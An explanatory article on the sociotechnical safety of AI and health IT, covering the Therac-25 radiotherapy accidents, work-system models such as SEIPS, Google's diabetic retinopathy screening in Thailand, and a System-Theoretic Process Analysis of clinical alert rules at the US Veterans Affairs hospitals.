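# Sociotechnical Analysis of AI Safety in Healthcare and Other High-Stakes Settings

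## What makes AI safety a sociotechnical matter

Sociotechnical analysis of AI safety is the study of an AI tool together with the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the rules they work under. Its premise is that a tool that performs well in testing can still injure patients, or fail to help them, once a hospital uses it. The approach predates modern AI. Social scientists began it in British coal mines around 1950, and safety engineers developed it by studying accidents. One of the most widely cited involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s.

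### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with a beam of electrons. Eleven machines were installed in clinics in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three died from the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters.

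The Therac-25 had two modes. It treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which required an electron current about a hundred times stronger. A rotating turntable put the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient received a huge dose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam in such a case. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently excluded programming errors. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification.

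The Therac-25's software had at least two fatal timing faults. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed her correction because she finished it within that time. Her screen showed the electron prescription, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against the 180 prescribed. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, and the hospital physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it. At Yakima, Washington, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. On that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable, and the operator happened to press "set" at that moment.

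The operators had little chance of noticing. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*, describes error messages that consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most malfunctions, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had grown insensitive to the messages, and that her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. When "Malfunction 54" came up at Tyler, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose. The operator there was used to the machine's quirks and pressed P. She could not see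 or hear the patient in the shielded room, because the video monitor was off that day and the audio monitor did not work.

The clinics also did not learn from one another. In June 1985 a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked AECL whether the beam could come on without the scanning that spread it out, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After an injury at Hamilton, Ontario, in July, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It wrote to American users without mentioning that a patient had been hurt. It then announced that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". The hospital at Yakima relied on that figure when it ruled out an overdose in a patient with unexplained burns, a year before the Yakima accident described above. In November 1985 Canadian regulators asked for an independent interlock on the turntable,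 but AECL did not install one. US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The software bug alone does not explain the accidents, because the Therac-20 had the Tyler bug too, and its interlocks kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and began making unusual typing mistakes, and he traced the blown fuses to the same bug. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

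### The basic terms

They had in mind a sociotechnical system, in which people, technology, tasks, organisations and rules together produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, used a similar list in its study of health IT and added the outside environment of regulators and accreditors.

Safety engineers start from the loss, an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as injury to a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, the hazard was a beam at X-ray strength while the turntable was out of place. Engineers focus on the hazard because they can design it out, whereas they can't control other conditions, such as who is on the treatment table.

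The Therac-25 acted on the patient directly. Much medical AI is instead clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a particular patient, so a human decides how to act on the output before the patient is treated. The developer is the organisation that makes the tool, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, usually a hospital. In the Therac-25 case, AECL was the developer and the clinics were deployers, and much of what happened involved information that AECL failed to give the clinics.

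### Accidents without a broken part

The Therac-25 is in one way a poor example, because its code was wrong, which Leveson and Turner call fairly unusual. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) maintains that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program correctly follows a specification that is itself wrong. She gives no count, so the claim rests on her judgement as an experienced investigator.

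The National Academies committee retells a case of sociotechnical failure in a hospital. A doctor ordered potassium chloride through the hospital's computerised ordering system for an elderly patient whose potassium was low. She tried to limit the dose with a note in a comment box, but the system was not designed to interpret the note and the nurse missed or misread it, so the patient got too much. A second doctor then checked the notes, the medication list and the laboratory results, as a careful doctor should. Because the list did not display intravenous drips and the results dated from before the potassium drip, the patient still appeared to be short of potassium, and the second doctor ordered more. The committee found no coding error in the ordering system.

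Safety theorists call safety an emergent property for this reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an emergent property as one that is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated, or hardly possible, to describe part by part. An accident can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification.

The medication list was defective because it should have shown drips, but a tester who checked it against its specification would have passed it. Testers would learn that drips belong on the list by watching a second doctor rely on it, which means studying the system and not just the list.

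The same reasoning applies to an AI model. The AUC in the title is the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Kroll and colleagues class such scores, along with benchmarks for fairness or robustness, as properties of a component. They cite an American model that selected patients for extra care using the cost of their past care as a proxy for illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. It could have made the same error even if it had predicted cost perfectly.

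Some engineers want to include social factors in risk calculations. The traditional formula treats risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of an accident scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose multiplying this set by a number between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when the AI system, its operators and the organisation suit one another and above 1 when they do not. This at least stops analysts from leaving social factors out, but a single multiplier seems too blunt because it adjusts every scenario by the same factor. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, removed one scenario almost entirely but did nothing about many others.

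### From coal mines to control

The term "socio-technical" came from research into why productivity in Britain's newly nationalised coal mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, revisited his old colliery and found a seam where small groups swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism and accidents were low and output was high. Elsewhere in the same pit, under the mechanised "longwall" method, each man had one task and the supervisors had become coercive. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article described how the longwall method had broken up the earlier small teams.

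Their contribution was to study the work system as a whole and show that work using the same technology can be organised in different ways. The evidence was suggestive at best. The new seam also had better roof control, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation, and the researchers were more interested in output and morale than in safety.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two features of dangerous systems: interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in unplanned ways, and tight coupling, where problems spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a major accident in a system with both features is "normal", because it results from the design and more care by the operators will not prevent it. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, from the US government's patient-safety site, applies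 this theory to medicine and finds that many health care organisations are complex enough, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. The theory is better at identifying dangerous systems than at making them safer. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* presents a systems approach intended to overcome the theory's limitations.

In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese model", organisations use layers of defence to keep mistakes from causing injuries, but every layer has holes. People at the bedside or the console create some of these holes. Designers and managers created others years earlier, and Reason called these latent conditions. An accident happens when the holes in all the layers line up. The model gave hospitals a reason to look for causes beyond the last person who touched the patient.

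The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that new holes appear because people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work. Each adjustment makes sense at the time, but practice gradually moves towards the edge of what is safe. For example, when operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, AECL let them copy the data across with a few taps of the return key. According to Leveson, that change figured in several of the accidents. In a 1997 article, Rasmussen urged analysts to stop listing human errors and to study what shapes behaviour, including the "boundaries of acceptable performance".

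Leveson treated safety as a control problem, in which a person or device has to keep the system within safe limits. This controller needs the means to act, feedback about what is happening and a roughly correct picture of the process. The Tyler operator could act by pressing the P key, but her feedback was false and her picture of the machine was wrong. Manufacturers and regulators have the same needs. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, and the FDA itself received no reports from hospitals. Treating safety as a control problem lets analysts look for weak control before anyone is hurt, and Leveson and others developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to do this.

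Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. Suppose four layers each miss one dangerous case in ten. If they miss independently, one case in ten thousand gets through all four. If a single cause makes all four miss the same cases, one in ten gets through. The Therac-25 was closer to this second situation, since the same software positioned the turntable and checked its position. Leveson suspects that AECL arrived at its five orders of magnitude by multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent. The model also fits the potassium case poorly, because the ordering system worked as designed and the second doctor made the proper checks. The criticism about randomness is a little unfair to Reason, who attributes latent conditions to organisations and does not treat them as random. It applies better to the diagram and to people who rely on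 the diagram alone.

### Why the model still matters

The quality of the software, or of an AI model, still matters. Concluding otherwise confuses three claims of very different strength.

The claim that safety cannot be measured on the model alone is stronger than the claim that social factors affect safety, which is close to a truism. If poor training and thin staffing simply added a fixed amount of risk to whatever model a hospital bought, social factors would affect safety, but a laboratory ranking of models by safety would still hold in every hospital. The ranking breaks down when model and setting interact, so that the same improvement helps a great deal in one place and not at all in another. For example, correcting the Tyler bug would have saved some fuses on a Therac-20 and two lives on a Therac-25.

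That example also shows that model quality is important for safety, though not sufficient. Leveson and Turner insist on sound software engineering as a minimum, and Kroll and colleagues call good model metrics necessary. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf treat sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, since only technical analysis can determine whether the code works. They also complain that some technologists misuse the word "sociotechnical" to declare the hard social questions somebody else's job.

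In some deployments, a better model would improve safety very little. The Therac-20, with its interlocks, was one, and a ward where nobody is free to act on a correct alert would be another. But that conclusion needs evidence from the specific deployment. Where staff cannot independently check an output, as at Tyler, errors reach the patient directly, and the quality of the software matters most.

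## Mapping the work that surrounds a clinical AI tool

To judge whether an AI tool is safe in a particular hospital, analysts first have to find out how people there do the work it will be used in. Written procedures are a poor guide to this. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers and designers have in mind, from work as done, which is what staff actually do with the time and equipment they have. Staff often depart from procedures for good reasons, and a developer who does not know about these departures may build a tool that does not fit the way staff work.

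In Thailand's screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, a nurse photographs the patient's retina and an eye specialist elsewhere reads the photograph. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* and learned that photographs reached the specialists by two routes. Nurses emailed the normal-looking ones in batches covering several weeks, and the answers usually took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking ones by instant message and usually heard back within days, occasionally within hours. Anyone who timed only the email route would overestimate how much an instant AI result could help the patients who most need it.

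### How analysts study the work

Observation is the slowest method. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) examined barriers to using robots on hospital wards. An engineer on the research team shadowed nursing staff at a New England hospital for 53 hours over 16 sessions. The engineer asked them to think aloud, kept quiet while they were with patients, and returned to each unit until further visits revealed nothing new. All the sessions took place during the day, so the findings may not hold for night shifts.

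Interviews supply people's reasons, which an observer cannot see. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (Park, Ock and colleagues, 2026), a blood bank worker in Seoul said that doctors sometimes had the bank hold far more blood than they needed. The hospital then looked well stocked to the central blood centre, as it would have to an analyst who relied on the stock records, but in an emergency there was little blood that anyone could use.

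Analysts then draw a process map. In a "swim-lane" map, each role has its own lane, so every handover appears as a line crossing between lanes. Park and colleagues drew one for blood transfusion and found that the process took a good deal of coordination between doctors, nurses and blood bank staff.

A process map can leave out what a step is for. Mark Sujan, a human factors specialist, points out in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare* that a nurse who checks an infusion pump is also finding out how the patient feels. If software adjusted the pump instead, the patient would lose that visit, but the map would show only that one step had been removed.

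### SEIPS and the eight dimensions

Analysts use a model to avoid overlooking parts of the work. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* (Kushniruk and Kaufman, 2025) describes the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) as a widely used model. Its creators, Pascale Carayon and colleagues, divide the work system into five elements: people, tasks, tools, physical surroundings and organisation. Together these elements shape the processes of care, which shape outcomes for patients and staff. People then change the work system in response to those outcomes.

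SEIPS 2.0 includes patients and families among the people who do the work, and SEIPS 3.0 covers the patient's path from one place of care to the next. A simplified version, SEIPS 101, combines the organisation and the surroundings under "environment", so its four headings are people, environment, tools and tasks (PETT). In a "PETT scan", the analyst notes what helps and what hinders under each heading, then examines how the entries affect one another.

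Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh, who study the safety of health IT, published a different model in 2010. It has eight dimensions:

- hardware and software
- clinical content, such as the data and the rules behind an alert
- the human-computer interface
- people
- workflow and communication
- the organisation's own policies, procedures and culture
- outside rules and pressures
- measurement and monitoring

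Sittig and Singh have since extended their advice to AI. In *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care* (2024), they urge hospitals to involve everyone affected and to assess how the system performs.

Sittig and Singh's eight-dimension model separates technical problems better than SEIPS does. The potassium overdose in the previous section involved a comment box that the software could not interpret and a medication list that left out drips. SEIPS puts both under one heading, tools. The eight-dimension model classes the comment box as an interface problem and the list as a clinical content problem, and different people would have to fix them. It also has a separate heading for monitoring, so an analyst has to ask who would notice if the tool got worse.

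SEIPS covers the physical and human side of care better than the eight dimensions do. The eight dimensions have no heading for the room, so an analyst could complete all eight and never record that it was too bright for a retinal photograph. SEIPS also covers outcomes, including those for patients after they leave the building. An analyst would probably find more with the eight dimensions if staff use the tool at a desk, and more with SEIPS if the tool depends on a room, a camera and a patient who has to travel.

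### A blood-ordering tool in Seoul

Park and colleagues applied SEIPS 101 to a machine-learning tool at the 2,764-bed Asan Medical Center before wider deployment. Surgical teams prepare blood before an operation, often by a fixed rule for each procedure. The tool instead recommends an amount for each thoracic surgery patient, based on the patient's details, laboratory results and planned procedure. After a pilot session, the team ran two focus groups with five doctors, six nurses and three blood bank workers. The participants saw a demonstration, marked up a diagram of the transfusion process and used sticky notes to sort their expectations under the four PETT headings. The team recorded roughly how many people in each group had raised each idea.

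Both groups expected the tool to reduce the differences between cautious and adventurous prescribers and to increase checking. One participant explained that staff were used to preparing a standard two or three units. If the tool recommended eight for one patient and five for the next, nurses might have to confirm the number with the doctor each time. Participants also noted that the tool did not account for rare blood types or earlier allergic reactions.

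Participants disagreed about whether the tool would reduce waste, although the researchers had expected personalised predictions to make better use of blood. Of the six people in the second group, one expected less waste and at least four feared more, for instance if the tool overestimated or staff did not trust it.

The two groups also raised different concerns. All three blood bank workers were in the first group, and only that group said clear communication with the blood bank was critical. In the second group, made up of doctors and nurses, at least four people wanted the doctor to keep the final decision, and at least four said the tool's speed would matter. Nobody in the first group raised either point. The groups were too small to show that job titles explain the difference, but an analyst who held only one of the meetings would have missed some of these concerns.

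These findings are forecasts, since the participants were imagining the tool as part of their existing records system. The participants were also describing work as imagined, although they were the people who would have to do it.

### Eleven recurring challenges

*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, January 2026) presents a framework of difficulties that recur across tools and settings. The research began with fieldwork at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a machine-learning tool to help prevent falls among older people. The lead author spent more than 100 hours there between December 2022 and May 2023 and held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators. The team compared its findings with 22 published studies that had followed similar tools over time.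 Finally, in five workshops, 15 health and welfare practitioners sorted the challenges by when each was most likely to arise.

| Stage of care | Challenge | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Data arrive in unexpected units, types or formats |
| | Poor environmental conditions | The workplace degrades the data, for example through bad lighting |
| | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or policy keeps useful data out of the tool |
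| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff rely on cues that the tool does not have |
| | Mismatched objectives | The tool predicts one thing while staff are deciding another |
| | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the person who decides |
| Initiating action | Insufficient causal information | Staff want to know what would help, but the tool only predicts |
| | Value conflicts | The tool brings out disagreements about what the organisation values |
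| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool cuts across existing lines of communication |
| | Limited understanding | Staff struggle to understand how the tool works |
| | Additional labour | The tool creates work that nobody did before |

Some of these are mundane. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was introducing a warning system that used the results, so the model's assumptions about those results no longer held. At another site, software produced a medical history for each patient, but doctors rarely saw it because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver it. In the falls programme, staff tried to work out which services to offer from the factors that had most influenced a prediction. Those factors were good for predicting falls, but services could not change many of them.

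Reinmund and colleagues think earlier writers were too quick to blame either designers who misunderstand care work or technology that is too rigid for it. They describe three ways a challenge can arise. Managers far from the point of care may settle the design early, for example by choosing to predict long-term costs when front-line staff need to know about immediate risk. The technology may be unable to represent what matters. Or staff may improvise once they have the tool. The framework's term for this is "deviating from scripts", which is close to the idea of work as done.

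The framework gives analysts a common vocabulary, but it mainly covers whether a tool performs well and gets used. For seven of the eleven challenges, the stated consequences include staff using the tool less or relying on it more selectively. Patients may lose out from this if the tool is good but be protected if it is bad, so an analyst still has to work out which challenges are dangerous.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

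One of the 22 studies took place in Thailand and was run by Beede's team at Google. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. A specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), whereas Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes regular visits to 11 clinics over eight months, alongside a trial of the system's performance.

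Lighting belongs under surroundings on the SEIPS map. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in rooms that were not dark enough, and some photos were blurred or had dark areas.

Image rejection belongs under tools. Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard, because a poor image might hide signs of disease. It rejected more than a fifth of images, towards the upper end of the 3% to 24% reported in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of similar systems in use. The review also mentions a study in which the AI classed 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist classed 16%, so a rejection rate partly reflects how strict the developers chose to be.

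Patients' travel is classed under people and outcomes, but an organisational rule caused much of it. Under the trial's original protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Rejections frustrated nurses when they believed the eye was healthy, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing the image.

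Internet speed falls between tools and surroundings. The system sent each image to a remote server, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours, or one every twelve minutes. Uploading one image of each eye would take two or three of those minutes, so outages, repeat photographs or something else must have taken much of the rest.

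A badly lit room, a strict threshold and a referral rule are separate entries on the map, but together they caused the unnecessary journeys. Changing any one of them would have prevented some of the journeys. Google's team changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This did not require a better model or better rooms, but it took up the time of specialists, whose workload the tool was supposed to reduce.

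The system helped some nurses refer patients with a positive result sooner. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and several nurses hoped the system would support those readings.

In *AI in the "Real World"*, the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo (2020) argues that Google did this research too late, and that nurses and patients could have warned the developers about these problems before deployment. Beede and colleagues correctly describe the study as research done before widespread use, and patients in the trial had medical supervision. But Okolo has a point about the referral rule, because a few days of taking test photographs in the clinics would have given the team a rough idea of how many patients the rule would send away.

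Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later reported good trial results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Among 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who re-read the images. The system and the specialists were almost equally good at recognising patients without such disease. Screening ended in March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their study, so the trial offers little evidence about the new workflows that Google went on to design with clinicians. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, add that the trial did not show whether more patients saw a specialist, or whether there would be enough specialists to treat them.

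Google has since formed partnerships with companies that aim to provide six million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports more than one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, with results in as little as two minutes. The problems of 2020 did not stop the project, but this figure comes from Google and does not show how many people's sight was saved. Google also funded all its published research in Thailand and India up to the time of *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review that praises the company's candour about the difficulties.

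### Turning a list into priorities

These studies produce long lists. Georgadarellis and colleagues recorded 78 barriers to robots and condensed them into 20 themes, with missed lunch breaks listed alongside aggressive patients and fear of liability. Park and colleagues ended up with 61 ideas. A hospital manager who can make only two or three changes may fairly object that such a map includes everything without ranking it.

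Counting how many people mention a problem does not solve this, because it measures what comes to mind rather than what is dangerous. In Seoul, several people in each group talked about the screen layout, but only one of the 14 warned that the tool might cause harm if staff did not fully understand its purpose. When the groups described problems they had met in transfusion, nobody mentioned checks of the patient's identity, perhaps because they thought those checks worked well. A ranking by mentions would put identity checks last, even though giving a patient the wrong blood can be fatal.

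Defenders of these maps can reply that a ranking depends on which loss the hospital wants to prevent, how often each problem occurs and how often it reaches a patient, and that no general model contains these facts. The map shows where to look for them, and the answers differ from place to place. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that one device rejected 17.5% of pictures in Uganda and 2.6% in Bangladesh. The researchers attributed the difference to weaker preparation and supervision in Uganda, where rejections fell after more training. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, uncontrolled lighting and power problems left 26% of images ungradable, and darkrooms and other fixes raised the usable share to 95.6%. In India, *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy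 screening models* found that 38% of people refused screening at health centres, mainly because of the distance, against 13% where it took place in the community. A better model would not have helped the people who stayed at home, and a fixed order of priorities would have led at least one of these programmes to work on the wrong problem.

This reply works for common problems, which a team can count in a few weeks. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because an observer could easily spend 53 hours on a ward without seeing one. To find those, analysts have to start from the loss and reason backwards to the ways the system could produce it, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

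## Finding hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and works down to the decisions that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the actions that could be unsafe, and work out why a person or a program would take them. They can then use these causes to identify changes to the system.

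Both engineers later took part in a study of clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*). The team interviewed experts about the alerts in the VA's new electronic health record, made by Oracle. The alerts are triggered by rules, and a typical one reminds the doctor when a patient has taken a certain drug for some months without a blood test. The study therefore mainly concerns rule-based software, not models that learn from data.

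### Losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system choose which outcomes count as losses, and these need not be injuries. The VA study has six: patient death or serious injury, staff burnout, damage to the organisation's reputation, fewer patients treated, weaker ties with academic and other institutions, and unsustainable costs.

Analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise them to describe each hazard as a state of the whole system rather than a broken part. An analyst who writes "brake failure" at this stage may overlook accidents in which the brakes work. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in the description, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

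The VA study identifies three hazards: a patient receives less than an acceptable standard of care, staff cannot use the health IT in clinical conditions, or unauthorised people obtain patient data. The first comes close to the mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against, because "less than acceptable" does not specify the dangerous condition. Its sub-hazards, such as the health IT not accurately reflecting the patient's condition, are more useful.

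Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a condition the system must meet. Here, the health IT must reflect the patient's condition accurately. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint, which applies when the hazard occurs anyway. If the record is wrong, someone must detect the error and act on it before it harms the patient. The VA study does not list its constraints, but many of the weaknesses it describes concern detecting errors.

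### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that shows the controllers, what each one acts on and what feedback it receives. A controller may be a person, a team or a program, and its process model is its representation of what it controls.

At the VA, a clinician who wants a new alert asks a clinical council, a group of clinicians from one specialty who meet regularly. If the council agrees, it sends a request to the health IT team, which decides whether the rule is feasible, writes it and puts it into the live system. The software then checks patients' records against the rule and alerts clinicians. The vendor, Oracle, supplies the record system and ready-made "model rules", which make up about a third of the VA's catalogue.

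Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, labelled the arrows in an earlier diagram of this kind. Together with the VA study's own descriptions, they give this picture:

| Controller | Main control actions | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical council | Requests new rules from the health IT team | Its members' own experience of alerts at work |
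| Health IT team | Writes, deploys and fixes rules | Voluntary problem reports ("tickets") from clinicians; temporary logs |
| Decision support software | Alerts clinicians and blocks some orders | Data in the patient's record |
| Clinicians | Treat patients, order tests, enter data | Alerts; patients' symptoms and responses |
| Vendor | Supplies the record system, model rules and updates | Error reports and requests from its customers |

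The research contract was short, so the team concentrated on the first four rows. The diagram also includes the vendor, administrators, regulators and insurers, but the study does not analyse their actions. It therefore cannot explain why the vendor does not reliably announce new versions of model rules, which has left the VA several versions behind on some of them. The study recommends investigating the cause.

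### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask when it would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities, which the VA study applies to the health IT team's job of fixing rules:

- Not giving the action: the team does not fix a rule when the rule is broken.
- Giving the action: the team fixes a rule and the fix has unintended consequences.
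- Giving it at the wrong time: the team fixes a rule before anyone has validated the clinicians' complaint, or after the rule has already slowed the whole system.
- Giving it for the wrong duration: the team stops work before the fix is complete.

Each entry names a controller, an action, how the action goes wrong, and a context. The context matters most, because fixing a rule is normally good and is unsafe only in certain contexts.

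The study also lists unsafe actions by the software and the clinicians. In one, the software recommends the wrong dose when a user types a decimal without a leading zero. In another, a clinician enters a drug as free text, where the rules cannot detect it, much as the doctor in the potassium case typed a limit into a comment box. The appendix tabulates such actions for four controllers, and the team developed 13 of them further. The team considers neither list complete.

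### Four classes of loss scenario

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios to explain why the unsafe actions they have listed might occur. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these scenarios into four classes and illustrates them with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

The lander's computer was supposed to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and briefly signalled a landing, so the computer shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Every part worked as designed. The unsafe control action was shutting off the engines in the air, and the cause was false feedback, the second of Thomas's classes.

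The table below applies the classes to an unsafe action by a VA clinician. The first three examples come from the VA study, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Class | What goes wrong | How a patient could get a treatment known to be dangerous for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The information is adequate but the decision is unsafe | An alert appears, but it looks just like alerts that hardly matter, and the clinician dismisses it |
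| 2. Feedback | The controller does not get the right information | A clinician orders two clashing drugs together, and the software checks each one only against drugs already in the record |
| 3. Control path | The decision is safe, but a different instruction arrives | A clinician prescribes a safe drug, and a pharmacy that is short of stock substitutes another |
| 4. Controlled process | The right instruction arrives, but the result is as if the unsafe one had | The patient also takes old tablets left over at home |

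An investigator who saw only the outcome might blame the clinician in all four cases. The classes distinguish the cases, which need largely different remedies. For example, making serious alerts look different from other alerts would help only in the first case.

### One broken rule, from cause to remedy

Kim describes a rule that prompts clinicians to order a laboratory test for patients on a particular drug, which the rule identifies by a code in the health record. If the code changes and nobody updates the rule, it keeps checking for the old code and stops prompting clinicians. Patients could then keep taking the drug without the test that would have shown it was harming them. The unsafe control action is that the health IT team does not update the rule when the drug's code has changed.

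Kim first asks why the team might not act even if the drug database correctly shows the new code (class 1). She suggests that the team might think the job belongs to someone else, or that another group has already done it. The team might be under orders to freeze all changes. Whoever wrote the rule might have entered the drug's brand name and forgotten the generic one, so the team wrongly believes the rule covers both. Or the team might see that the alert is not firing and conclude that the rule is working as intended.

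The VA study then considers the case where the team never learns that a rule is broken because no clinician has submitted a ticket (class 2). Tickets are voluntary. Some clinicians will complain about a rule that irritates them by firing too often, but they won't notice that a rule has stopped firing unless they happen to remember that its alert used to appear.

The VA already has data that could reveal when a rule has stopped firing, including how often each rule fires. A sudden drop to zero would be easy to spot, but no one is responsible for checking these figures. The system keeps detailed logs for only 30 days, so they may be gone by the time someone notices the fault, which makes it hard to diagnose.

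Three of the study's five recommendations apply to this scenario. The first is to give every rule an owner who watches for changes in medical guidelines and checks that the rule still works as intended. The second is to monitor outside changes such as new drug codes, ideally with automatic tools that identify the affected rules. The fourth is to hire enough people to review existing rules as well as answer tickets. The team would need staff time to prevent the fault by monitoring drug codes or to catch it by monitoring firing rates. The study also favours keeping logs for longer, which would help the team diagnose a fault but not discover it.

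Testing the rule before launch would not have helped, because it worked then. Nor would telling clinicians to pay more attention to alerts.

### Seven systemic factors

Thomas and colleagues looked for causes that recurred across the scenarios and grouped them into seven systemic factors:

1. Unused, delayed and missing feedback. The VA has data on how rules perform, but no group monitors them. Staff record the reason for each rule when they approve it, but nothing links that record to the live rule afterwards.
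2. Reaction instead of prevention. The health IT team learns of faults mainly through tickets, often after a clinician has run into the problem while treating a patient.
3. Too few resources. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules. The servers are also under strain, and an overloaded server may skip a rule without telling anyone.
4. Inadequate oversight. Neither the vendor nor the VA carries out an effective hazard analysis of the software, and no government requirement to do so seems to exist.
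5. Competing priorities. Specialties want different things from the same rule, and the VA also shares its systems with the Department of Defense.
6. No clinical owner for the rules. A few specialties, such as pharmacy, have "super users" who sometimes take on the role informally. Many other groups wrongly assume that the health IT team owns every rule.
7. Little learning from past harm. The health IT team receives no structured feedback from investigations of harm to patients, even when a decision support rule directly caused the harm.

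With a staff of four, each person would be responsible for 1,000 rules. Reviewing every rule once a year would mean about four reviews per person every working day, on top of the tickets and requests for new rules. Assigning an owner to each rule would not achieve much without more staff.

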